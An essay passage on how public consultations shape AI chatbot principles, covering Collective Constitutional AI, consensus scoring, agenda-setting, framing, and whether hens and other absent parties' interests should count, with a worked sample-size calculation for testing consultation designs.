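"The AI should never be harmful to anyone" reached the final list, but the researchers merged it with a seed statement and reworded it as an instruction to prefer whichever response is "least likely to cause harm to the user or anyone else". Because the template replaced "never" with "least", the rule no longer forbids anything. The automated judge uses it only to compare two responses, and still picks one even if both are bad for hens.

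Suppose a farmer asks how many hens will fit in a barn. One response gives the highest legal number. The other also says that hens kept that close together cannot spread their wings. If "anyone" means only people, neither response is clearly more harmful, and the judge may prefer the shorter one. If it includes hens, the judge should prefer the response with the warning.

The word "anyone" could mean only people, or it could include animals. In everyday English it usually means a person, and most of the list is plainly about people. But a separate principle refers to injuring "a human being", so a reader could argue that "anyone" must be wider. The votes don't settle this, because nobody asked participants which they meant. An organiser could ask them, "Should this rule also cover animals?", and then write either "any person" or "any person or animal". Participants would then have chosen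 the rule's scope themselves, even if they preferred the narrower version.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) later tried a different method with groups that included Sri Lankan journalists and people returning from long prison sentences. CIP's *Community Models* describes how the AI compares each user's question with the group's constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. A rule about animals could therefore affect the answer to any question about a barn, even if no training prompt had mentioned one. But the groups still chose their principles by GAC, and CIP found that people agree on broad values much more easily than on how an AI should act on them. For example, "Be kind to animals" would not specify whether the model should interrupt the farmer.

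### Other ways to decide

The table applies several rules to three invented statements, assuming two opinion groups of equal size. In both groups, 80 per cent agree with the "little-known" statement, 5 per cent disagree and 15 per cent pass. For the "divisive" statement, 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree, and nobody passes. In both groups, 45 per cent agree with the "puzzling" statement, 5 per cent disagree and 50 per cent pass.

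| Rule | Little-known | Divisive | Puzzling |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of all votes | In | In | Out |
| More than half of those who took a side | In | In | In |
| At least 75% of all votes | In | Out | Out |
| At least 75% in the least favourable group | In | Out | Out |
| GAC of at least 0.723 | Out | Out | Out |

A simple majority makes it easiest to adopt a rule on considering animals, whether the rule is for or against it. If 55 per cent of participants agree that a chatbot should never bring up animal welfare, that rule passes, though a supermajority requirement or a consensus score would probably stop it. Without a new rule, the model keeps its existing behaviour, so requiring broader agreement helps absent parties if the model already treats them reasonably well and hurts them if it ignores them.

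A method closely related to GAC ranks statements by their approval in the least favourable group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes a process that ranks responses this way, using groups defined by age, gender, religion, race and political party. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show that the two methods can disagree. In their example, 100 people are divided into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people in total approve a statement. If 60 per cent of each group approves, the GAC is 0.36. If 43 per cent of the large group and all of the small one approve, the GAC rises to 0.43, although most of the large group no longer approves. The other method ranks the first case higher, because approval in the least favourable group is 60 per cent rather than 43.

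Blair and colleagues also found that GAC can depend heavily on how the software draws the groups. In data from the 2007 French presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou had the most approvals of 12 candidates, but GAC ranked him 11th. When they hid more than half of the votes, GAC's rankings became noticeably less reliable. When they hid votes in a way that imitated how Polis chooses statements to show, GAC's rankings at low voting rates tended to run opposite to those from the full data.

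In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast only about 14 per cent of the possible votes, within the range where Blair and colleagues saw these problems. Blair and colleagues were promoting their own rival scores, and approving a presidential candidate differs from agreeing that a chatbot should be honest. Still, their results are a good reason not to read much into a statement missing the cut-off by a few hundredths.

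Other methods try to represent the range of opinion instead of looking for agreement. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) warn that seeking consensus can erase minority voices. They tested a principle called justified representation. If 1,000 people are choosing 75 statements, it requires that whenever 14 people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something on the final list.

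The principle gives a minority only limited protection. If 14 people want a rule about hens and one of them also approves of "The AI should be honest", a list that includes the honesty statement satisfies the principle without mentioning hens. A stricter version assigns participants evenly to the chosen statements, so that a few popular ones cannot represent nearly everybody. Hafid and colleagues found that no method was best on every measure, though a version that also avoided near-duplicates did well when choosing one to five statements.

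An organiser can also keep a consensus rule and publish a minority report, which lists popular statements that failed to reach consensus, with their votes and the reasons people gave. The developer would have to respond to these statements but would not train the model on them. Puzzling statements need a separate list, because a low score does not show what people would think if they understood the issue. Polis reports already have a suitable section, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty* describes as a list of statements that drew a "pass" from more than 30 per cent of the people who saw them. It suggests using the list to educate people and open a discussion.

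An organiser could reserve an hour of a live session for statements from that list, invite a witness and then hold another vote. The 30 per cent threshold would miss the little-known statement, however, since only 15 per cent passed on it. Representatives in Taiwan's vTaiwan process similarly use statements from Polis only as a starting point for negotiations in person, according to *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024).

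A reasonable compromise is to count only people who took a side, require 75 per cent agreement in the group that agrees least, and require that at least two-thirds of voters in each group took a side. The little-known statement would be accepted, the divisive one would go into a minority report, and the puzzling one would go to the live session. The organiser should set these thresholds before the vote and apply them to every subject, since a lower threshold for animals alone would be hard to defend.

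### The same people under different rules

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that shows how much a decision rule can matter to people who come later. Participants were put in groups of five, with each group representing a generation. A group shared a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

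When each person decided alone, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation refilled, and none lasted to the fourth. The researchers then had each group vote on an amount and gave every member the median of the five votes, and all 20 pools survived throughout.

Most of the difference comes from how the requests are combined. If three people want 10 units and two want 20, they take 70 when each decides alone, and the pool is gone. If they vote, each gets the median request of 10, so the group takes 50. The share asking for 10 units or less also rose to 88 per cent when people voted, apparently because voting reassured them that nobody could take advantage of their restraint.

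The vote had to bind all five members to protect the pools reliably. When the median bound only three members and the other two took what they liked, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting and 1.5 per cent under partial voting. A rule for one company's chatbot is closer to partial voting, since a farmer who dislikes the chatbot's advice can switch to another one.

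Median voting worked because most people already wanted to leave something for the next group. If three of the five had wanted 20 units, the vote would have emptied the pool. Hauser and colleagues also measured restraint with money, using later participants to stand in for future generations, so the result offers little evidence about animals. It does show that an organiser can get opposite outcomes from people with similar wishes.

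An AI exercise could use the median if it offered a scale instead of separate statements. Suppose 100 people say what a chatbot should do when its advice could make animals suffer: 20 choose "never mention it", 25 "mention it if asked", 35 "add a short warning" and 20 "always discuss it fully". No option has a majority, but the median is a short warning, and 55 people want at least a short warning. The organiser would have to test the scale beforehand, because adding more options at one end could shift people's answers towards that end.

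### A record of what happened to each statement

Readers should be able to see what happened to a concern about absent parties, whatever rule an organiser chooses. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* prints each policy clause beside the public response that supports it, so readers can trace a rule back to its source but cannot see statements that never became rules. Huang and colleagues were unusually open in publishing a table of merged statements. But its row for the principle on accepting all types of people lists two statements about asking users for clarification, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot tell from the table what participants originally wrote for that principle.

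A better record starts with the participants' statements and traces what happened to each one. The table shows how such a record might look for two invented statements in an exercise that used the GAC cut-off.

| Step | Statement about suffering | Statement about cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | "think about animals suffering when giving advice" | "dont help people hurt animals" |
| Moderation | Kept; reworded as "The AI should consider animal suffering when it gives advice" | Kept; reworded as "The AI should not help people hurt animals" |
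| Votes (agree, disagree, pass) | 80%, 5%, 15% in both groups | 88%, 6%, 6% in one group; 86%, 8%, 6% in the other |
| Selection | Score 0.64; left out; 94% agreement without passes | Score 0.76; included |
| Merging | Not reached | Merged with "The AI should never be harmful to anyone"; the word "animals" lost |
| Final instruction | None | "Choose the response that is least harmful to anyone" |
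| Training prompts about animals | None | 3 of 2,000 |
| Test of the finished model | 20 questions about barns; welfare mentioned in 2 answers | 20 requests for help with cruelty; 19 refused |
| Developer's reply | To discuss at the next live session | To restore "or any animal" |

The organiser should start the record before moderation, while the original wording still exists, and include statements about future people, ecosystems and any other group that could not attend. Someone who did not merge the statements should record what changed in the merging, since the person who dropped a word may not notice that it mattered. Where possible, the organiser should also show the final instruction to the participant who wrote the statement and record whether they think it still means the same thing. If nobody mentioned animals or future people, the organiser should record that, along with the question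 participants were answering.

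## Fair agenda-setting or steering: how to tell

Even a complete record of how a statement about hens got through moderation, voting and merging can't show whether participants would have cared about hens if the organiser hadn't brought them up. A critic can always claim that the organiser planted the concern and then reported it as the public's. Anyone judging the process has to decide when that claim is true.

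### How an organiser could get the answer it wants

Suppose an animal charity pays for a public consultation on a chatbot's rules. It writes several seed statements in favour of protecting animals, invites a welfare scientist, shows a film of hens in a crowded barn and asks each small group to speak as hens for ten minutes. At the end, 78 per cent of participants agree that the chatbot should warn farmers about animal suffering, and the charity announces this result as the public's view.

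The charity could defend every step. The seeds put animals on the agenda, the scientist corrects mistakes, and the exercise helps people imagine an unfamiliar life. Nobody lies to the participants or stops them from disagreeing. But every step favours the same result, and the charity could have predicted that result before inviting anyone. A poultry trade body could have used seeds about food prices, a farm economist and an exercise in feeding a family on a low wage. The same people might then have wanted the chatbot to stick to the farmer's question. If either sponsor can get the answer it wants by choosing the materials, neither can fairly present its result as the public's view.

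Research on real assemblies gives this objection some support. In *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) cite a study of Ireland's climate deliberations in which how often speakers mentioned a proposal helped to explain whether members adopted it. They consider it "problematic" to treat an assembly's results as simply the public's true preferences, because the results also depend on the information members receive and the choices they can make.

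An organiser can also influence the result by defining what the issue is about, which researchers call framing. *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes* (Barisione, 2012) examines Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 event in which 367 people from 27 countries discussed pensions and other subjects in Brussels. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 per cent.

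The briefing paper for Tomorrow's Europe gave arguments for and against each of four approaches to pensions, but its framing was less balanced. It opened by explaining that Europe was ageing and that fewer workers would have to support more pensioners, and the only two facts it highlighted were about this trend. Only the last four of its 18 arguments concerned fairness, physically demanding jobs or the risk to individual pensioners. A think tank committed to European integration drafted the paper, and members of only four of the European Parliament's eight political groups reviewed it.

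Barisione argues that a frame like this can bias a deliberation even if the procedure has no visible flaw, no participant notices the frame and no organiser intends it. The pension case doesn't prove that this happened, since good arguments for a later retirement age may have changed participants' minds. Barisione accepts that only an experiment could separate the two explanations. Still, a consultation on animals could easily have the same fault. Its briefing could give equal space to arguments for and against warning farmers, yet treat hens' suffering as the whole issue and never mention a farmer's wish to run a lawful business without moral advice.

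The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects when the organiser then presents the result as the voice of the people. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) explains that supporters of mini-publics say both that the members mirror the population and that deliberation filters out uninformed opinions. Random selection may make the members representative at the start, but if the deliberation works, their views will have changed by the end and everyone else's will not. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to claim that they still speak for the people.

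Lafont also rejects the idea that because the members are ordinary people, other citizens can defer to them. On a disputed subject, a random sample includes people from both sides, so a farmer has no reason to assume that the majority shares a farmer's values. A farmer who checks the majority's reasons and finds them convincing is no longer deferring to the majority.

This criticism applies equally to a consultation that leaves animals out, because its participants also learn things the wider public doesn't know. The criticism is mainly a reason to report results carefully. It would be accurate to say that most participants wanted a warning after hearing from a welfare scientist and a farmer, but not that the public wants one. Lafont thinks a minority can legitimately use such a result to challenge majority opinion and reopen a debate, because the minority is asking people to reconsider,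 not to defer.

### What an organiser selects by saying nothing

The usual reply to the charge of steering is that leaving animals out is also a choice. This reply draws on an old argument about power in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), which criticised political scientists who looked for power only in open disputes. Powerful people can also use "nondecision-making", the paper's term for confining politics to "safe" issues so that some grievances never come up for a decision.

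One of their examples comes from a study of a small American town. The school administrators had grievances but kept quiet because rural values dominated the town, its leaders decided everything unanimously, and few of them were professionals. Nobody had to turn the administrators down, so a researcher who studied only the town's decisions would have found no conflict over schools.

A participant in a chatbot consultation could be in a similar position. They might think of hens, read a series of statements about users and humanity, and conclude that hens are off topic. No moderator would have deleted anything, and the organiser could truthfully report that nobody mentioned animals. CAST's *Who holds the power* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, warns that the people who set an assembly's agenda can keep large questions off the table or ignore challenging conclusions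 as "out of scope". Its example is members of the French climate convention who supported alternatives to a growth-based economic model.

The advocacy group Animal Ethics makes the same argument about AI in *Why current language models should align* (2026). It argues that developers who train a model to avoid racism and sexism but not to consider animal suffering have implicitly assumed that they can ignore animals' interests. On this view, no training is neutral, so nobody can object to including animals merely because doing so expresses a value.

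The reply is right that silence has effects, but not every omission is a nondecision. Bachrach and Baratz say that researchers can observe both the hidden grievance and the customs that hold it back. If no participant had thought of animals, there was no grievance to hold back. An organiser can check whether people held back by asking everyone at the end, "Was there anything you wanted to raise but thought was off topic?" Because Bachrach and Baratz's theory is about people who keep quiet, it can explain why a participant doesn't mention hens, but not whether the group should discuss them.

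*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. An organiser who forgets about animals has probably run a biased process, while one who leaves them out because the company sells software to poultry farms is steering it. Participants may not notice the difference, but a judge should be much more suspicious of the second organiser's later claims.

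Some designs are fairer than others, even though all of them have effects. Every map of electoral districts helps some candidates, but drawing one to keep a particular party in office is still gerrymandering. Likewise, the animal charity can't excuse its one-sided consultation by saying that leaving animals out would also have influenced people.

Assembly designs also differ in several ways at once, so they don't fall into a simple ranking from open to closed. Demski and colleagues found that expert opinion strongly shaped the discussions and recommendations of Climate Assembly UK, while members of the French convention developed their own proposals over several drafts. The committee that set the French agenda included two citizens chosen by lot. But only the British organisers balanced members' attitudes to climate change, and the French members favoured climate policies more than the general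 public did.

### Whose interests should count

People who disagree about whether to include animals in a consultation on AI rules often have a more basic disagreement about why anyone should consult the public at all.

One answer is that AI should do what humans want. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose aligning powerful systems with the "will of humanity", meaning every person's considered preferences about the future. They believe humanity should choose its own future, and argue that any other target risks taking that choice away. Animals would then matter to the extent that people care about them. A developer that thinks people care too little about hens could try to change people's minds, but could not build its own view into everyone's chatbot.

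Konya and colleagues add that a system affecting only some people should probably follow those people's wishes. That seems to make being affected a reason for having a say, and a chatbot's farming advice affects hens. They could answer that a hen has no considered preferences about the future to record. This is a good explanation of why a hen has no vote, but it doesn't explain why her suffering should count only if humans mind it.

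The opposite answer is that animals have a claim whatever people want. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret discusses AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret compares this with an AI that follows only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Men might, on reflection, want to treat women fairly, but few people would accept a system in which women's interests depended on that.

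Moret reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in reply, suggests that human preferences already include concern for animals' wellbeing, and that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares about animals more than people do. Moret answers that factory farming is evidence that human preferences may give animals little weight. Moret's argument is about a superintelligence, which could do far more damage than a chatbot advising one farmer, and Moret accepts that other considerations might outweigh the argument. But an organiser who finds the comparison with women convincing will not think that a public vote can settle whether hens matter. That organiser should ask the public only how to protect animals, and admit that the goal is fixed, instead of asking an open question with one acceptable answer.

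A third answer is that the public should first decide who counts. This fits Gabriel's argument that when people disagree about morality, they need a fair way to choose principles. It also means the organiser doesn't have to impose a view. But someone has to vote on who counts, and those left out of that vote have the most to lose from it, as women did when male electorates and parliaments decided whether they could vote.

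An organiser can reduce this difficulty by separating who votes from whose interests the voters consider. Only people can vote, but they can decide that a chatbot should take hens' interests into account. Their decision can also be temporary. Ovadya and colleagues mention, for example, that a democratic decision could bind a company for two years. A time limit suits a decision about whose interests count, because people's views on that have changed a great deal. This third approach is probably the most workable for a company consulting the public on a chatbot. Someone who agrees with Moret could take part without accepting a "no" as final.

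### Doubts about asking the public

Some philosophers question whether public input is the right way to choose an AI system's values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare letting ethics experts choose with letting the people affected choose. If everyone knew which values were correct, a developer could justify its rules by deriving them from those values. Nobody knows this, so supporters of public input hope that a fair political process can justify the rules instead. Steingrüber and Baum examine several arguments for this and find gaps in each.

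One argument for letting the public choose AI rules is that people know what is good for them and will choose accordingly. This is a decent reason to ask users about tone or privacy, but it doesn't apply to rules about hens, because the people choosing those rules won't experience the conditions in the barn.

Another argument comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as reliably. People who have grown up with the same habits also don't judge independently. If most of them tend to overlook animals, consulting ten times as many people will make the answer more stable but no more accurate.

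Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in the argument that public input prevents companies from coercing users, but that argument depends on whether a chatbot's rules coerce anyone. A farmer who dislikes a warning about hens can ignore it or switch to another product, as long as others are available. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input, along with safeguards against a monopoly in AI.

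One proposed way to combine public and expert input would suit absent parties well. Members of the public first list the considerations they think relevant, and then experts add any that are missing. A welfare scientist could add hens to the participants' finished list, and a label would show readers that the concern came from the scientist. When a seed statement inspires twenty similar ones, readers can't tell where the concern came from.

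*Representing Animals* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that consulting people on animals' behalf could leave the animals worse off. It responds to philosophers who want human representatives to vote for animals because, in their view, animals' interests are simple enough for people to identify. The article argues that if those interests are that simple, deliberation is redundant and may give opportunists a chance to bargain away the animals' protection. We don't hold votes on whether a person has a right to life. If animals' interests are complicated, the case for letting humans vote on their behalf fails.

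A chatbot consultation could do this kind of harm. Suppose a model already mentions hens' welfare to farmers, and its developer asks the public whether it should. If 60 per cent say no, the developer has a new reason to remove the behaviour, and the hens would have been better off if nobody had asked. The argument is weaker where no protection exists, since there is nothing for a vote to remove. It also applies more to people who cast votes for animals than to a witness who explains what hens need. A cautious developer could announce a minimum, such as never helping with illegal cruelty, and ask the public only whether to go further.

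### When the company names animals and the public does not

Animal Ethics points out that Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". The public's principles from Collective Constitutional AI name no animals. This difference is awkward because it may look as though Anthropic asked the public and then decided for itself.

The absence of animals from the public's list doesn't show that the public objects to including them, because the organisers had not asked about animals. Removing Anthropic's wording on animals out of respect for the list would therefore be a mistake. Anthropic can keep the wording without overriding anyone, provided that it presents it as its own decision, but it would be better to ask the public about animals next time.

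The company's position would be much harder if participants had heard both sides and clearly said that a chatbot should not consider animals. Someone who agrees with Konya and colleagues would want the clause removed, while someone who agrees with Moret would let the company keep it, as it might keep a rule against racism that a majority disliked. A company can set its grounds for a veto beforehand, as Ovadya and colleagues require at level 2 of their scale, and include any protection for animals that it considers non-negotiable. If it announces such a protection only after losing the vote, participants can reasonably conclude that it would have accepted only one answer.

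A company can have good reasons for a veto. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding itself to a process that left participants poorly informed is risky. But a company that sets aside a vote against animals because participants were poorly briefed must be equally ready to set aside a vote in animals' favour for the same reason. The same consistency applies to a company that rejects a rule protecting hens because farmers are valuable customers, and it should publish that decision and its reasons as prominently as any other veto.

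A company could also find out whether the public rejects all concern for animals or only a demanding version of it. Animal Ethics describes a modest standard under which AI systems avoid causing significant suffering when they can do so without greatly sacrificing their other goals. People who don't want a chatbot to lecture farmers might still accept one sentence about a cheap way to prevent animal injuries.

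### Five tests for a judge

A judge can apply the following tests to a consultation that includes animals or future people, and also to one that leaves them out.

1. **Did the organiser publish its reasons in advance?** The plan should list the seeds, witnesses, exercises and voting thresholds, with a reason for each, before recruitment begins. An organiser who already knows the result can find a reason for almost anything. Publishing a bad reason doesn't make it good, but critics can object while there is still time to change the plan.
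2. **Did the witnesses disagree about what the issue was?** Two scientists who argue over the best way to reduce hens' suffering both accept that suffering is the issue. Participants should also hear from someone who thinks the issue is a user's right to a straight answer. Barisione recommends asking people with different outlooks how they would define the subject, then involving them in writing the briefing. Some experiments suggest that competing frames cancel each other out, though Barisione notes that there has been little research on this.
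3. **Could participants reject the organiser's frame?** They should be able to conclude that the chatbot should ignore animals, or that the organiser asked the wrong question, and see that conclusion in the final report. In CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), the centre notes that scholars and practitioners want members to have more control over the agenda. At a minimum, the final ballot needs an option for having no rule on the subject.
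4. **Did someone without a stake run it?** Nobody is neutral about animals, since every organiser either eats them or doesn't. This test is about money, reputation and campaigns. A charity or an AI company can pay for a consultation if an independent body chooses the witnesses and writes the report. The RSPCA's assembly and the Global Dialogue on animal communication would both have some trouble here, because each involved an organisation with an interest in the subject.
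5. **Would the organiser treat a cause it dislikes in the same way?** An organiser may add hens because a chatbot's advice affects them and they can't attend. Some people would say the same about foetuses, and others about AI systems. The organiser doesn't have to include every such group, but its reason for refusing one must be a reason it would accept against hens.

The fifth test is the hardest to apply, because it concerns something the organiser hasn't done. A general rule makes the test more concrete. For example, an organiser could promise a pair of opposed seeds and ten minutes with a witness for any group that at least 5 per cent of participants name in answer to an opening question. The organiser would have to accept whichever groups qualified, including unwelcome ones, and accept that hens might not be among them.

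The animal charity's consultation would do badly on these tests. It could pass the first by publishing its plan, but the charity called no opposing witness, chose everything itself and would surely complain if the poultry trade body did the same. A company might do no better if it has a commercial stake and asks only how its chatbot can best serve users.

### Measuring how much the design matters

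An organiser can measure the effect of adding animals by randomly assigning participants to one of two versions of the consultation. The inclusive version adds seed statements and a one-page briefing about animals, and a talk by an animal welfare scientist. The neutral version doesn't mention animals and should spend the same amount of time on another subject, such as privacy, so that both groups deliberate for equally long. At the end, everyone privately answers the same question: "Should the chatbot tell farmers when its advice could cause animals to suffer?"

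Suppose the organiser wants to be able to detect a rise in support from 40 per cent in the neutral version to 55 per cent in the inclusive one. The number of people needed in each version is roughly:

7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² = 170

The figure 7.85 is based on the conventional choices of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points (the experiment's "power") and a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The terms in brackets measure how much individual answers vary, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 40 to 45 per cent, would take far more people, about 1,530 in each version.

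The formula works only if people answer independently, which they don't after an hour of discussion at the same table. To correct for this, the organiser multiplies the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r measures how similar the members' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With tables of eight and an r of 0.05, each version would need about 230 people, or 29 tables. With Polis conversations of 100 people and the same r, it would need about 1,010 people, or ten conversations. A single assembly of 50 is much too small, but its organiser could test the briefing and seeds online beforehand.

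If support does turn out to be 40 per cent in one version and 55 in the other, the organiser will know that the design matters, but not which version is biased. The neutral version may have produced too little support because participants never thought about hens or didn't know how they live, or the inclusive version may have produced too much because participants guessed what the organiser wanted. Either could explain the 15-point gap. There may not even be a correct level of support to find, since many people have no settled opinion about chatbots and hens until someone asks.

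More versions would help narrow down the explanation. The organiser could divide 680 people equally among four versions: one with no witness on animals, one with an advocate for the warning, one with an opponent and one with both. If support is about 55 per cent with the advocate alone and about the same with both, the advocate's case has survived a challenge. If support falls back to about 40 per cent with both, the rise with the advocate alone depended on nobody answering. The version with both witnesses is the best guide to what people think after a fair hearing, because they hear both sides. It could still mislead if one witness was a much better speaker.

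The organiser can also ask participants which answer they thought it wanted, and test whether they learned anything about hens. If people in the inclusive version learned little but could easily guess the organiser's view, the rise in support is suspect. Finally, the organiser can tell everyone about the experiment, including who paid for it, show them the material from the other versions and let them vote again. It should publish both votes and which version participants thought was fairest.
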